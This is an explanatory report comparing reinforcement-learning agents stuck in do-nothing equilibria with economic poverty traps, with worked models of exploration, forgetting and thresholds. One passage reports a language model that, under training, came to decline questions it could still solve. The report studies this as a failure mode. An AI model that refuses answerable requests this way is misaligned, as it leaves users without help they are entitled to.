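# Agents that learn to do nothing, compared with economic poverty traps

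## Training by reward, idle options and poverty traps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts toward behaviour that scored well, which sometimes means doing nothing.

A standard practice problem shows how this can happen. An agent controls a car at the bottom of a valley and has to get it to a flag on the hill to its right. The engine is too weak to climb straight up, so the car must rock back and forth to gather speed. In *Mountain Car Continuous*, a version in the public library Gymnasium, the agent loses up to 0.1 points for each push, depending on its force, and earns 100 points for reaching the flag. An attempt stops after 999 steps. A car that never moves scores 0, while one that pushes at random, with every force equally likely, loses about 33 points on average if it misses the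 flag. So until the agent happens to reach the flag, standing still is the best-scoring behaviour it has found, and training makes it more likely to stand still.

Economists study a similar-looking pattern. Some people stay poor for decades while their neighbours do not, and one explanation is a poverty trap, in which low wealth itself keeps people poor unless a large enough push lifts them over a threshold. Whether an idle agent is in such a trap depends on how the terms are defined.

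### How reward changes behaviour

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities, such as pushing left 30% of the time, pushing right 50% and coasting 20%. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action or at the end of an attempt. Exploration means trying actions that the agent currently rates as worse, in case they turn out to be better. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the usual practice, in which the agent adds a random disturbance to the action its policy favours. The paper calls the car's reward signal "deceptive" because it can push the policy in the wrong direction before the first success. Training works only if the car finds the flag early enough for the 100 points to outweigh the pull toward stopping.

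A policy gradient is a training method that makes actions more likely when they earn more than a reference level, and less likely when they earn less. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the reference level is zero, so a positive score raises the probability of the action just taken and a negative score lowers it. A score of exactly zero changes nothing (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026, *Zero Collapse*). Other versions subtract a reference level, typically an estimate of the average score, which makes individual updates less erratic without changing their average direction.

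One update in numbers may help. Take an agent with two actions. Idling always pays 0. Trying pays −1, because the agent is clumsy. At the start it tries half the time, so its average reward is −0.5, which serves as the reference level. Trying falls 0.5 short of that level and idling beats it by 0.5. A simple rule, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, use for their analysis, changes each action's probability in proportion to two things: how likely the action already is, and how far its reward lies from the average. With a step size of 0.4, the probability of trying changes by

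0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.1

and so falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The next update takes it to about 0.30. After ten updates the agent tries less than once in a hundred times.

With only two actions, the rule reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between their rewards, where p is the probability of trying. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and roughly 0.01 when p is 0.01. If trying began to yield a reward of +1 when p was 0.01, the next update would raise p by only 0.004, about a twenty-fifth of the rise that the same reward would have produced at the start, when p was 0.5. An agent that almost never tries gets almost no evidence that trying has become worthwhile. But p is still above zero and the update still raises it, so recovery is slow but possible. Much of the disagreement about idle agents is over whether recovery is slow or impossible.

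Standing still in the valley is an idle option, an action with a safe, known payoff that needs no skill. Kumar and colleagues trained agents to bid in auctions, where the idle option was to bid too low to win, which costs nothing and earns nothing. A language model can idle by declining to answer, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports a model that came to decline questions it could still solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model trained on a task it could almost never answer correctly. In 30 steps, the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, or word fragments.

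An agent has reached a do-nothing equilibrium when it almost always takes the idle option and its training updates no longer move it away from doing so. The term doesn't specify what caused the equilibrium or how long it will last.

### Transition curves and thresholds

The economist's main tool here is the transition curve, a graph that gives tomorrow's wealth for each level of wealth today. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, in *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), a study of very poor households in Bangladesh, write a simple version as

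K(t+1) = s·A·f(K(t)) + (1 − δ)·K(t)

K is a household's productive assets, such as cows, carts and land. The function f turns assets into earnings, and A stands for whatever makes this household or its village more or less productive. The household saves a share s of its earnings, and a share δ of its assets wears out. Tomorrow's assets are today's savings plus what remains of today's assets.

Along a 45-degree diagonal line on the graph, tomorrow's wealth equals today's. Wealth grows where the curve runs above the diagonal, shrinks where it runs below, and stays the same where the two cross. A crossing is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, because a household that gains or loses a little wealth then returns to the same level. If the curve passes from below to above, the crossing is unstable, and any small disturbance grows. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Economic dynamics*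 illustrates this with a ball balanced on top of a hill with a valley on either side. An unstable crossing between two stable states is the threshold below which wealth falls back to the low state and above which it climbs to the high one.

Poor people earn little and so save little, which limits their future income, but this feedback does not necessarily create a poverty trap. The standard growth model in economics, due to Robert Solow, contains the same feedback and has no trap. *Growth, Poverty Trap and Escape* (Bose, 2024) works through an example in which people save a constant 20% of what they produce. More capital raises output and therefore saving, but each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, while wear and tear rises in proportion to capital. Capital per person therefore settles at about 3.4 units from any starting point above zero.

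Bose then changes only the assumption about saving. Very poor people now save 10%, because most of what they have goes on getting by, and the rate rises toward 20% as capital passes about 2 units. The model now has two stable states, at 1.09 and 3.43 units of capital, with a threshold at 1.93. Someone who starts at 1.8 falls to 1.09, while someone who starts at 2.1 rises to 3.43, even though both have the same technology and follow the same saving rule.

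The bend in the curve produced the trap. The curve can cross the diagonal from below only if, at some level of wealth, an extra unit today brings more than one extra unit tomorrow. A saving rate that rises with income can cause such a crossing. So can an investment that can't be divided, such as a cow, though the curve may then jump over the diagonal instead of bending across it.

In their survey *Poverty Traps* (2026), Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues speak of a trap only where there are two or more stable states and the low one means absolute poverty. They acknowledge that other economists also apply the word to a single low state. In Bose's model, that would be a society where everyone saves 10% at every level of wealth. By the same equation, it settles at about 1.1 units of capital, which is hardly better off than the trapped people in the other version. If a person in the single-state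 society receives 2 extra units, the gain is eventually lost, whereas a trapped person who receives the same amount rises to 3.43 permanently. Bandiera and colleagues defend the narrow definition because two stable states can justify a large, one-off transfer, while a single low state calls for regular support. This section uses the narrow definition for both households and agents.

### Carrying the idea over to agents

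The axes can show quantities other than wealth. CORE Econ's *Vulnerability to poverty* draws the same S-shaped curve for human capital, with parents' skills on the horizontal axis and their children's skills on the vertical axis. For an agent, the natural quantities to plot are its skill at the task and its probability of trying.

An agent is trapped only if its reward for trying depends on how often it tries. The two-action agent above is not trapped, because its rewards were fixed at −1 for trying and 0 for idling. It therefore had one stable state, and idling was the better choice.

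Shi and colleagues prove that a trained agent can be in this position. Their agent chooses between two actions, S and E, and must represent three features of its surroundings in a two-dimensional internal code, so some features have to overlap. Training fits the code to the data that the agent's own choices produce. If the agent always picks S, features 1 and 2 come to overlap in its code. This does no harm under S, where the two features never appear together, but a lot of harm under E, where they sometimes do. In their main example, S then earns 0 and E earns −0.5, so the agent keeps avoiding E. If it switched to E and refitted the code, E would earn +0.5. Both "always S" and "always E" are stable, and there is exactly one unstable probability of choosing E between them, somewhere between 0.38 and 0.62. An agent that starts below it drifts to S, and one that starts above it drifts to E.

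This is the economist's picture of a poverty trap, with the probability of an action in place of wealth. The model is very small, and S is only the lower-paying action, not specifically an idle one. The proof shows that reward training can have a threshold, but not how often real training runs have one.

The comparison between idle agents and poor households is this report's own, and papers on one subject rarely cite papers on the other. The closest work does the reverse, using neural networks to model people. In *An Economy of Neural Networks*, Kuriksha (2021) simulated an economy whose households decide how much to save using neural networks trained on their own past. Some households fell into what Kuriksha calls "learning traps" and saved nothing, while others saved far too much. Shahid (2026) instead takes an analogy for passive agents from psychology. The agent in that paper tracks a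 measure of its own helplessness and forces itself to act when the measure gets too high.

People look ahead, and Bandiera and colleagues review evidence that households just short of a threshold cut their food and other spending to save their way across it. A policy-gradient update lacks this foresight because it is based on rewards the agent has already collected. An agent just below a threshold will therefore slide back even if one more step would take it across. In this respect, agents should be easier to trap than people.

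### Three explanations for staying at the bottom

Bandiera and colleagues sort the causes of lasting poverty into traps, shocks and traits. In a trap, the threshold just described keeps people poor. In the shocks explanation, there is no threshold and people are slowly escaping poverty, but bad harvests or illnesses keep interrupting their progress. In the traits explanation, something fixed about the person or the place, given the available technology, makes income settle at a low level.

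Each has a counterpart in an idle agent. *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (2021) describes the plainest form of the trap, the "Boring Policy Trap". A learner compares a dull, steady option with a better but more variable one. After an unlucky run, it rates the better option too low, stops choosing it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the rating. The learner has no way out if the dull option's reward never varies, as with an idle option such as standing still, which gives a reward of exactly 0 every time.

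On the slow-progress view, the agent will eventually leave the idle option, because it still tries something else now and then and the tiny updates add up. Such a state is metastable, meaning it lasts a very long time but is not permanent. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* includes one run in which a larger model had been declining everything and, late in the run, stopped doing so.

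An agent that idles because idling brings the highest reward corresponds to a household that is poor because of fixed traits. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) trained agents on a simulation that links the economy and the climate. Under one of its reward functions, the agent chose "noop", the do-nothing action, as often as it could because that collected the highest reward. The parallel is a little loose, because a household's traits belong to the household or its village, whereas a designer usually chooses an agent's rewards and can change them.

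Traps, fixed traits and slow progress look alike from outside. In all three cases, a single survey of a village shows poor people, and a training log shows a long row of zeros. Balboni and colleagues explain that traps and traits produce the same outcome once things have settled, so telling them apart requires watching people who cross the threshold. Those people will drift back if traits kept them poor and keep rising if a trap did. Few people cross unaided, since nearly everyone is close to one stable state or another. Slow progress is hard to rule out because observation always stops at some point. Kumar and colleagues report that winning bids never became impossible for their bidding agents, but became so rare that no lasting recovery appeared before training ended.

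The explanations can also be true together, and Bandiera and colleagues think they usually are. They doubt that researchers will make much progress by searching for a single dominant cause of poverty.

Researchers can run experiments on agents that they could not run on people. CORE Econ remarks that economists can make some poor people richer and see what happens, but could hardly make rich people poor for an experiment. A researcher can do both to an agent. One can copy it, start one copy inclined to act and another inclined to idle, train them under identical rewards, and see whether they end up behaving the same way. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on neural networks, and agents that started out leaning toward different actions came to opposite rankings of which action gave more reward.

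## A worked model of an agent that can idle or practise

Two equations are enough to compare agents that can idle or practise. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from any real agent.

The agent can either try a task or idle. Its skill, s, is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A success earns 8 points and a failure loses 2, so an attempt earns 10s − 2 points on average. Idling always earns 1 point. Trying therefore earns more than idling on average only when s is above 0.3, the break-even skill.

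The probability of trying, x, changes at the rate

x(1 − x)(10s − 3)

This is the two-action rule from earlier, except that time now runs continuously and the reward for trying depends on skill. Skill changes at the rate

0.1x(1 − s) − ds

The first term represents practice. An agent that tries more often learns faster, but its gains shrink as its skill nears 1. The second term represents forgetting, where d is the share of its skill that the agent loses per unit of time.

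The trap exists only because skill affects how often the agent tries and trying also affects skill. If the agent tried half the time regardless of its skill, and d were 0.01, its skill would settle at 0.83 from any starting point. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, get the same result from a very similar model of a person who can do tasks alone or delegate them to an AI system. When the person delegates a fixed share of tasks, skill settles at a single level. When the share depends on how well each option has been working, there are two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation.

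Bandiera and colleagues describe the household version of this loop as running through "productive capacity", meaning anything that people can buy from their earnings, build up over time and use to earn more. The agent, by contrast, doesn't buy its skill. It can always practise, but it doesn't because its attempts have earned less reward than idling.

### The race between learning and giving up

Suppose first that the agent never forgets, so d = 0, and compare two agents that both start by trying half the time.

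One agent starts with a skill of 0.1. Its attempts give an average reward of −1, while idling gives 1, so x starts to fall immediately. It is still practising, so its skill rises, but too slowly to stop the fall. After about 2.6 time units, it tries less than 1% of the time and its skill is only 0.13. Its skill then stays there because it gets almost no practice.

The other agent starts with a skill of 0.28. Its attempts initially yield 0.8, slightly less than idling. Its x dips from 0.5 to 0.486 while its skill rises to 0.3. After that, trying yields more than idling, and x and s both rise toward 1, where each attempt yields 8.

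Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives the exact boundary between these outcomes. With no forgetting, the quantity

ln(1 − x) − 100s − 70 ln(1 − s)

stays constant as the agent learns. It follows that an agent starting at x = 0.5 gets through if its skill is above roughly 0.197. An agent that starts by trying 90% of the time needs a skill of only 0.105, while one that starts at 10% needs 0.261. The threshold is therefore a line on a graph of x against s, and neither number on its own tells us which side an agent is on. Huang and Vishnoi prove that their model has a dividing line of this kind too. The less skilled the person is, the less delegation it takes to send them to the low state.

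### Why the learning rule matters

Whether the low-skill agent stops for good depends on the factor x(1 − x). Biologists call the update rule with this factor the replicator equation, in which a type spreads through a population when it does better than average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this equation to the natural policy gradient, a variant of the ordinary policy gradient that corrects for how strongly each internal setting affects the agent's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the ordinary gradient gives a similar but not identical equation.

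With two actions, the ordinary gradient differs by squaring the factor x(1 − x). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rate or Fate?*. Training adjusts an internal score, which determines x, the probability of trying. When x is small, rewards for trying barely move the score, and changes in the score barely move the probability, so the factor enters twice.

Squaring slows both recovery and giving up. If the earlier agent with a skill of 0.1 takes steps four times larger, so that the two rules agree at x = 0.5, its x falls to about 0.0002. But x shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is slow enough that the agent's total practice has no upper limit. Its skill passes 0.3 after roughly 4,000 time units. Under the replicator rule, x shrinks exponentially, so the total practice is finite and too small for this agent to recover.

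GRPO, a policy-gradient method for training language models, falls between the two. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Rad and colleagues calculate that, if the scoring contains no errors, the probability of the worse answer shrinks as 1/t². At that rate, total practice is finite again, so an agent trained this way could stop practising for good.

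The same agent with the same rewards can be stuck permanently or only for a very long time, depending on a detail of the training method. The calculations below use the replicator rule.

### Exploration against forgetting

Designers often prevent x from reaching zero by adding an exploration floor, a minimum rate at which the agent keeps trying actions it rates as worse. With a floor of 0.02 and no forgetting, the agent that started at a skill of 0.1 practises slowly but keeps what it learns, so it escapes. Its skill passes 0.3 after about 110 time units, and it is back to trying half the time after about 127.

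Forgetting can make the trap permanent. With d = 0.01 and the same floor, the agent's skill stalls near 0.17, where the little it learns from practice equals what it forgets. At that skill, trying still yields less reward than idling. Raising the floor to 0.05 lifts the stall point to 0.33, which is above break-even, so x begins to rise before skill reaches 0.33 and the trap disappears.

| Forgetting (d) | Exploration floor | Where skill settles if x stays at its minimum | What happens to the agent that starts at s = 0.1, x = 0.5 |
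|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.13 | Stays idle |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 | Skill passes 0.3 after about 110 time units |
| 0.01 | none | 0 | Stays idle |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | Stays idle |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | Skill passes 0.3 after about 120 time units |

The general condition is short. Call the floor m. An agent at its floor gains 0.1m(1 − s) from practice and loses ds to forgetting, so its skill settles where these are equal, at

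s = 0.1m / (0.1m + d)

The trap is permanent if this level is below 0.3, which is the same as saying that

0.1m × 0.7 < d × 0.3

The left side is what an agent at the floor learns when its skill is exactly at break-even, and the right side is what it forgets. If it forgets more than it learns at break-even, it can never get past that point unaided. With d = 0.01, the floor has to be above 0.043.

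If the agent forgets nothing, any floor above zero is eventually enough, although a floor of 0.001 would take more than 2,000 time units. Harder tasks need much more exploration. If the break-even skill were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the floor would have to be above 0.1, and at a break-even skill of 0.8 it would have to be above 0.4. The agent would then spend more than 40% of its time on something it does badly, and would lose a lot of reward by doing so.

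The assumed rate of forgetting therefore matters, and it probably differs between agents and people. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people had lost almost none of a skill right after training but a great deal after a year without using it. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. Household assets also wear out even when nobody uses them. An agent's skill, by contrast, stays intact while the agent is switched off and fades when further training overwrites it, so d depends on what else the agent is learning and may be close to zero.

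Besides a fixed floor, a bonus for varied behaviour can keep an agent exploring, and many training methods add one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the bonus's effect as an extra term that pulls the probabilities toward an even split. In the two-action case, the pull gets stronger as x nears zero, so x settles at a low level instead of vanishing. That level is lower when trying is less rewarding, so the bonus gives the least practice to the agents with the least skill, whereas a fixed floor gives every agent the same minimum.

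### Why a push has to overshoot

With a floor of 0.02 and d = 0.01, the agent is stuck at a skill of 0.17. Suppose someone raises its skill directly, perhaps by training it on examples of the task done well. Raising it to just above break-even should seemingly be enough to get the agent unstuck.

A skill of s = 0.301 is not enough to keep the agent from sliding back to 0.17. At that level, trying yields only 0.01 more than idling, so x rises slowly. The agent is still practising at the floor and forgets about twice as much as it learns. Its skill falls below 0.3 again in less than one time unit, before x has risen by even 1%.

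At s = 0.35, trying yields 0.5 more than idling. Skill still falls at first, to about 0.347, but x now grows quickly enough that practice overtakes forgetting after about two time units. After seven time units, the agent tries half the time. For an agent at this floor, the dividing line is a skill of about 0.312.

The longer an agent without a floor has been idle, the bigger the push it needs. If x has sunk to 0.0001, even a push that raises skill to 0.35 fails, because skill decays back to 0.3 in about 15 time units, while x is still below 0.01. Two agents with the same skill can therefore respond to the same push in opposite ways, and a skill test would not reveal the difference.

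Someone could instead raise x by briefly making the agent try more often, then letting training continue as before. At a skill of 0.17, x would have to jump from 0.02 to about 0.73. A smaller jump fails because the agent gives up again before it has learned enough.

All of these pushes move the agent without changing the rules, whereas raising the floor changes the rules and can remove the low state. Similarly, in the growth model that Bose analyses, the poor state disappears and no one needs a push if technology becomes at least about 15% more productive than in the worked example.

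### When idling pays too well

If the payoff for idling rises from 1 to 9, idling is best at every skill, because even a perfectly skilled agent earns only 8 per attempt. The probability of trying falls from any starting point, so there is one stable state and, by the narrow definition, no trap. Even a push that raised skill to 1 would have no lasting effect.

At intermediate idle payoffs, the agent's behaviour depends on its history. With a floor of 0.02 and d = 0.01, a practised agent has a skill of about 0.91 and earns about 7.1 per attempt, so it keeps trying until the idle payoff exceeds that. Once it has stopped and its skill has fallen to 0.17, it starts again only if the idle payoff falls below −0.33. Between −0.33 and 7.1, practised agents work and unpractised agents idle, even though their rewards are identical.

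Krakauer finds this kind of delay in a model of people who can do a task themselves or leave it to a tool. As the tool becomes more available, skilled users keep doing the task themselves at first, then suddenly become dependent. They regain their skill only when availability falls well below the level at which they lost it. In the model, people who never learned the task become dependent once availability passes about 0.38 of its maximum, whereas well-trained people last until about 0.87. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states in real people as only moderate and indirect, and proposes an experiment that would raise and then lower availability for the same people.

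### A planner in the same position

Someone who knew the two equations would consider future payoffs as well as immediate ones. Consider the agent with a skill of 0.1 and no forgetting. If it tried every time, its skill would reach 0.3 after 2.5 time units, by which point it would have fallen about 2.4 points behind an agent that idled. It would make up those points by about 5.3 time units from the start. After that it would be ahead, and its lead would eventually grow by 7 points per unit of time.

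Whether this is worth doing depends on patience. Suppose a planner discounts future points at a rate r per unit of time. Trying without a break from skill s is worth, compared with idling forever,

7/r − 10(1 − s)/(r + 0.1)

This is positive when s is above 0.3 − 0.07/r. A planner who cares only about the present has a threshold of 0.3, the break-even skill. A planner with r = 0.35, who values a point about 30% less for each time unit of delay, has a threshold of 0.1. Below r = 0.23, the planner practises even from a skill of zero.

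A gradient learner can also get through from below 0.3, as the agent at 0.28 did, but it does so without foresight. Its probability of trying falls slowly, and the agent gains skill in the meantime. The learner's threshold depends on how often it tries at the start. This makes no difference to the planner, whose threshold depends on how much later rewards count.

The agent lacks foresight in the sense that its update does not credit an attempt with the skill it will add to future attempts. In this model, that skill is the only reason to practise. Many reinforcement-learning methods do credit an action with rewards that come later in the same attempt, which is how the car in the valley can learn to roll backwards before driving forwards.

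Economists have mostly studied planners. Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, worked out how best to save when extra capital brings rising returns at first and falling returns later. Even a planner who makes no mistakes can face a threshold level of capital, which Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2015), in *Critical Capital Stock in a Continuous-Time Growth Model*, call the critical capital stock.

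Buera (2009), in *A dynamic model of entrepreneurship with borrowing constraints*, applies this to households. People in the model can work for a wage or run a business, but they can borrow only in proportion to their wealth, so a poor person's business would be too small to be worth running. Their choices depend on their talent for business:

- People with little talent never save for a business, however wealthy they are at the start.
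- People with a lot of talent save for one from any starting wealth.
- In between, each level of talent has its own threshold. Those below it run down their wealth and remain wage earners, and those above it save.

A household exactly at its threshold is indifferent between the two plans. A household below the threshold could save its way up, but it would lose more from the years of low consumption than it would gain from the business. The idle agent, by contrast, does not compare its two options.

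Buera's threshold can differ from the wealth at which a business starts to pay more than a wage. Talented people begin saving well below that point, while some less talented people who already have enough wealth to run a profitable business choose to spend it and return to wage work. The second group resembles the agent pushed to 0.301, which is above break-even for now but declining, except that these people choose their decline and the agent does not. How many households save their way out is an empirical question. In the version Buera fitted to US data, traps were unimportant because most of the people with the most profitable ideas eventually started a business.

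Firms face the agent's problem more directly when they change technology. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a producer who gets better at a technology by using it. Any one technology can only be improved so far, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. But the producer loses some expertise with each switch, and loses more when the new technology is a bigger advance on the old one. This initial loss can deter a producer from switching, much as clumsy first attempts can deter the agent from practising.

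Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, add patience to this model. A firm that considers only current profit switches only if the new technology pays at least as well immediately. The most experienced firms can therefore stay with the old technology, because they have the most to lose, while less experienced firms switch and eventually overtake them. Karp and Lee prove that a forward-looking firm switches at every level of expertise where a short-sighted one would, and typically at others too. When a forward-looking firm is indifferent between switching and staying, switching means an immediate loss. If firms are patient enough, this overtaking never happens.

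Foresight does not always remove the low state, though. In Giannini's *Endogenous Poverty Traps in Continuous Time* (2026), people can pay a one-off cost for a credential that makes them more productive but may later become obsolete. Some people in the low state have enough capital to pay but choose not to, because paying would leave them with too little to make good use of the credential while it lasted. Giving them a bit more money doesn't help, because they consume it. Giannini suggests making the credential cheaper and the chances to obtain it more frequent.

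Designers can also build some foresight into a machine. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024), a robot estimates how good it is at each of its skills, forecasts how much practice would improve them, and uses the forecasts to plan what to practise. In the main experiments, the robot optimistically assumes that its best improvement so far will happen again. The paper also explains that a forecast should never show practice making a skill worse, because the robot would then never practise that skill.

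## The view that doing nothing sustains itself

A model built to contain a trap is weak evidence that real agents fall into one. Better support comes from economists, who have described several ways poverty can reproduce itself, some of which also apply to agents. It also comes from studies of trained agents that stayed in a bad state even when their training data showed how to leave it.

The economic accounts share one feature with the worked model, which is that the first steps up cost something and earn little or nothing.

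### The nutrition trap

A body uses energy even at rest, and only food beyond that amount can fuel work. Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray built a theory of poverty on this fact in 1986, and Dasgupta sets out its steps in *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps* (2015).

One unit of food is the amount a body needs each day at rest. Someone who eats 1 unit a day can stay alive but can't work. Above 1 unit, more food allows more work, although each extra unit adds less than the one before. The formula work = √(food − 1) has this shape and keeps the arithmetic simple.

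| Food eaten per day | Tasks done per day | Food per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Suppose that workers own nothing and spend their whole wage on food. An employer then pays least per task at a wage of 2, which economists call the efficiency wage. A hungry person who offers to work for 1.25 would cost the employer more per task, at 2.5. If the land is too poor for employers to want to hire everyone at a wage of 2, some people get jobs and others who are just as able get none.

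If some of the workers have a small plot that yields 0.5 units of food a day, the employer gets the lowest cost per task by paying them a wage of 1. They then eat 1.5 units, do about 0.71 tasks, and cost 1.41 per task instead of 2, so the employer hires them first. The people who start with nothing are the most expensive to employ, even though they would accept very low pay.

This version leaves out time, which matters because the body's reserves shrink whenever a person spends more energy than they eat. Dasgupta argues that slight early differences between people grow as a result. Ray and Streufert (1993), in *Dynamic Equilibria with Unemployment Due to Undernourishment*, worked out a version with an unlimited number of periods. For many amounts of land, they found that a wide range of unemployment rates could each persist. They trace the unemployment to unequal initial land ownership and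 suggest that certain land reforms would reduce it.

This is the economic trap most like the idle agent's. The body's capacity for work corresponds to skill, since it determines what an attempt earns and declines when the person isn't earning. Resting metabolism resembles forgetting, because a person has to cover it before capacity can build up. But the agent itself stops attempting the task, whereas the hungry person wants to work and can't find an employer.

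It is doubtful that many people are in this trap. Bandiera and colleagues explain that a trap requires the product of two percentages to be above 1: the percentage by which nutrition improves when income rises by 1%, and the percentage by which income rises when nutrition improves by 1%. In recent experiments with cash transfers, estimates of how much food consumption rises when income rises by 1% range from 0.03% to 0.78%. Even at the top of that range, a 1% improvement in nutrition would have to raise income by about 1.3%. Bandiera and colleagues consider a calorie trap unlikely among adults, but they leave open a trap that works across generations, in which poor parents have undernourished children who grow up to earn little.

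### Investments that come in one piece

Some investments, such as a cow, cannot be bought in small parts. Two papers from 1993 modeled poverty traps based on such investments. Abhijit Banerjee and Andrew Newman wrote about the choice of occupation, and Galor and Zeira, in *Income Distribution and Macroeconomics*, wrote about education.

In an invented example of the mechanism, school costs 8, and an adult earns 10 over a lifetime without schooling or 40 with it. Everyone leaves a quarter of what they have to their only child, savings earn no interest, and nobody can borrow.

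Two children are equally able, but one inherits 7 and the other inherits 9. School costs 8 and raises earnings from 10 to 40. The first child is 1 short of the cost, so she earns 10, has 17 in all, and leaves 4.25 to the next generation, which can't pay for school either. Her family's inheritance settles at 3.33. The second child goes to school, earns 40, has 41 after paying for it, and leaves 10.25. That family can keep paying for school, and its inheritance settles at 10.67.

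Cheap credit would remove the low state, because a child with 3.33 could borrow the missing 4.67 and easily repay it out of 40. But Galor and Zeira's result only requires credit to be imperfect, not absent. If lenders want six times the loan back a generation later (about 6% a year for 30 years), the child with 3.33 would have 12 left after repaying, less than the 13.33 from skipping school. So the low state remains, although the threshold falls from 8 to 4.

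In the schooling version, the child lacks a skill, as the agent does, but buys it all at once instead of building it through practice. In the cow version, the missing thing is an asset, which has no counterpart in the agent. The step in the curve still applies to agents, because many tasks give no reward for partial competence. A car that gets halfway up the hill scores no better than one that barely leaves the valley floor. The closest equivalent to a loan would be a training method that keeps the agent trying until its attempts earn more than doing nothing would.

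### The aspirations trap

Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray published a theory in 2017 in which people's aspirations can keep them poor. As Bandiera and colleagues summarise it, the incentive to invest depends on the gap between what a person hopes for and what they can reasonably achieve. If the gap is small, the person is already satisfied and has little reason to save, while a very large gap makes saving look futile. People make the most effort when the gap is moderate. A poor person with low aspirations saves little and stays poor, which seems to confirm that the low aspirations were realistic.

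Some evidence suggests that aspirations affect behaviour. Bandiera and colleagues describe an experiment in rural Ethiopia that introduced people to successful role models. Six months later, those people had higher aspirations, saved more and sent more of their children to school than a comparison group. In a Kenyan experiment, a workshop on aspirations raised investment and living standards by itself, but it added nothing for people who also received a large cash transfer. Money may therefore raise aspirations on its own. Neither experiment shows two stable states, which would require following people for much longer.

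An agent has nothing equivalent to a person's aspirations, so it doesn't give up because the flag looks too far away. Changing a person's aspirations changes what they do, but changing the baseline in a policy gradient, which may look like an aspiration, does not alter where training leads on average.

Other human preferences can also move a threshold. Pham and Pham (2025), in *Wariness and Poverty Traps*, model people who give extra weight to the worse of the two periods of their lives. When productivity is low, a little of this concern makes people save more for old age, which shrinks the range of starting points that lead to poverty. When productivity is high, it makes them save less, which widens the range.

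### The hot stove effect

A person who burns a hand on a stove may avoid stoves from then on, and so never learn that they are usually cold. The "Boring Policy Trap" described earlier works the same way, and it does not require skill, a fixed cost or a shortage of money.

In a simple example, a learner gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing. Attempting its task gives +4 or −2 with equal probability, an average of +1, and practice doesn't change these rewards or their odds. The learner keeps a running average of its results from the task. It continues while that average is at least 0 and stops for good once the average falls below 0.

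Half of all such learners lose on the first attempt and stop there, with the task rated at −2. Some of the others stop later, after a bad run. The total share that stops, q, satisfies

q = 0.5 + 0.5q³

because a learner that wins first must then fall back by the equivalent of three losses before it stops. The solution is about 0.62. So 62% of learners give up on a task that is better than idling.

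The other 38% keep trying the task indefinitely, and their averages approach the true value of +1. No learner overrates the task permanently, because it keeps trying the task and the results correct its estimate. Learners that underrate the task have stopped trying it, so they get no new results to correct theirs. Requiring ten attempts at the start would reduce the share that stops from 62% to about 24%.

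Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March, and shows that a weaker version holds when learners take fewer samples instead of stopping. In one example, the true average payoff is 0 and the learner begins with two samples. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. After the new samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3, because just one new result is averaged with the two old ones. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners finish below zero.

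The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs. An idle option's payoff doesn't vary, so its rating is correct after one try, while the rating of the task can be badly wrong.

Careful reasoning only partly prevents underestimation. Denrell considers learners who use Bayes' rule and so give small samples no more weight than they deserve. Their beliefs are right on average across all learners, but most of them still underestimate, and a minority overestimate by enough to balance the average. Denrell also cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

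This loop depends on the learner's estimate of the reward, not its skill, so luck in the first few attempts determines who gets stuck. But the trap is permanent only if the learner stops trying completely. Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run as samples accumulate, so an agent that keeps exploring at some minimum rate, however low, would eventually correct its estimate.

### The car in the valley

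At each step, the car described at the start loses 0.1 times the square of its force. The force ranges from −1 to 1, so the car loses a quarter as much by pushing at half strength as it does at full strength.

If a car misses the flag, it loses 19% fewer points by making every push 10% weaker. This is true at any strength, so the incentive to stand still lasts until the first success. A car that pushed at full force for 200 steps and then reached the flag would keep 80 of the 100 points for reaching it, while one that pushed at full force for all 999 steps and missed would score −99.9.

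One success may not be enough to reverse the trend. Random pushing loses about 33 points over a full attempt, so it scores higher than standing still on average only if about a third of the attempts reach the flag.

Colas and colleagues measured how often this stops an agent. They ran 1,000 trials of each of two versions of DDPG, then among the most common methods for tasks with continuous actions. The agent reached the flag at least once within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials when they added random noise to its actions, and in 42% when they added the noise to its neural network instead.

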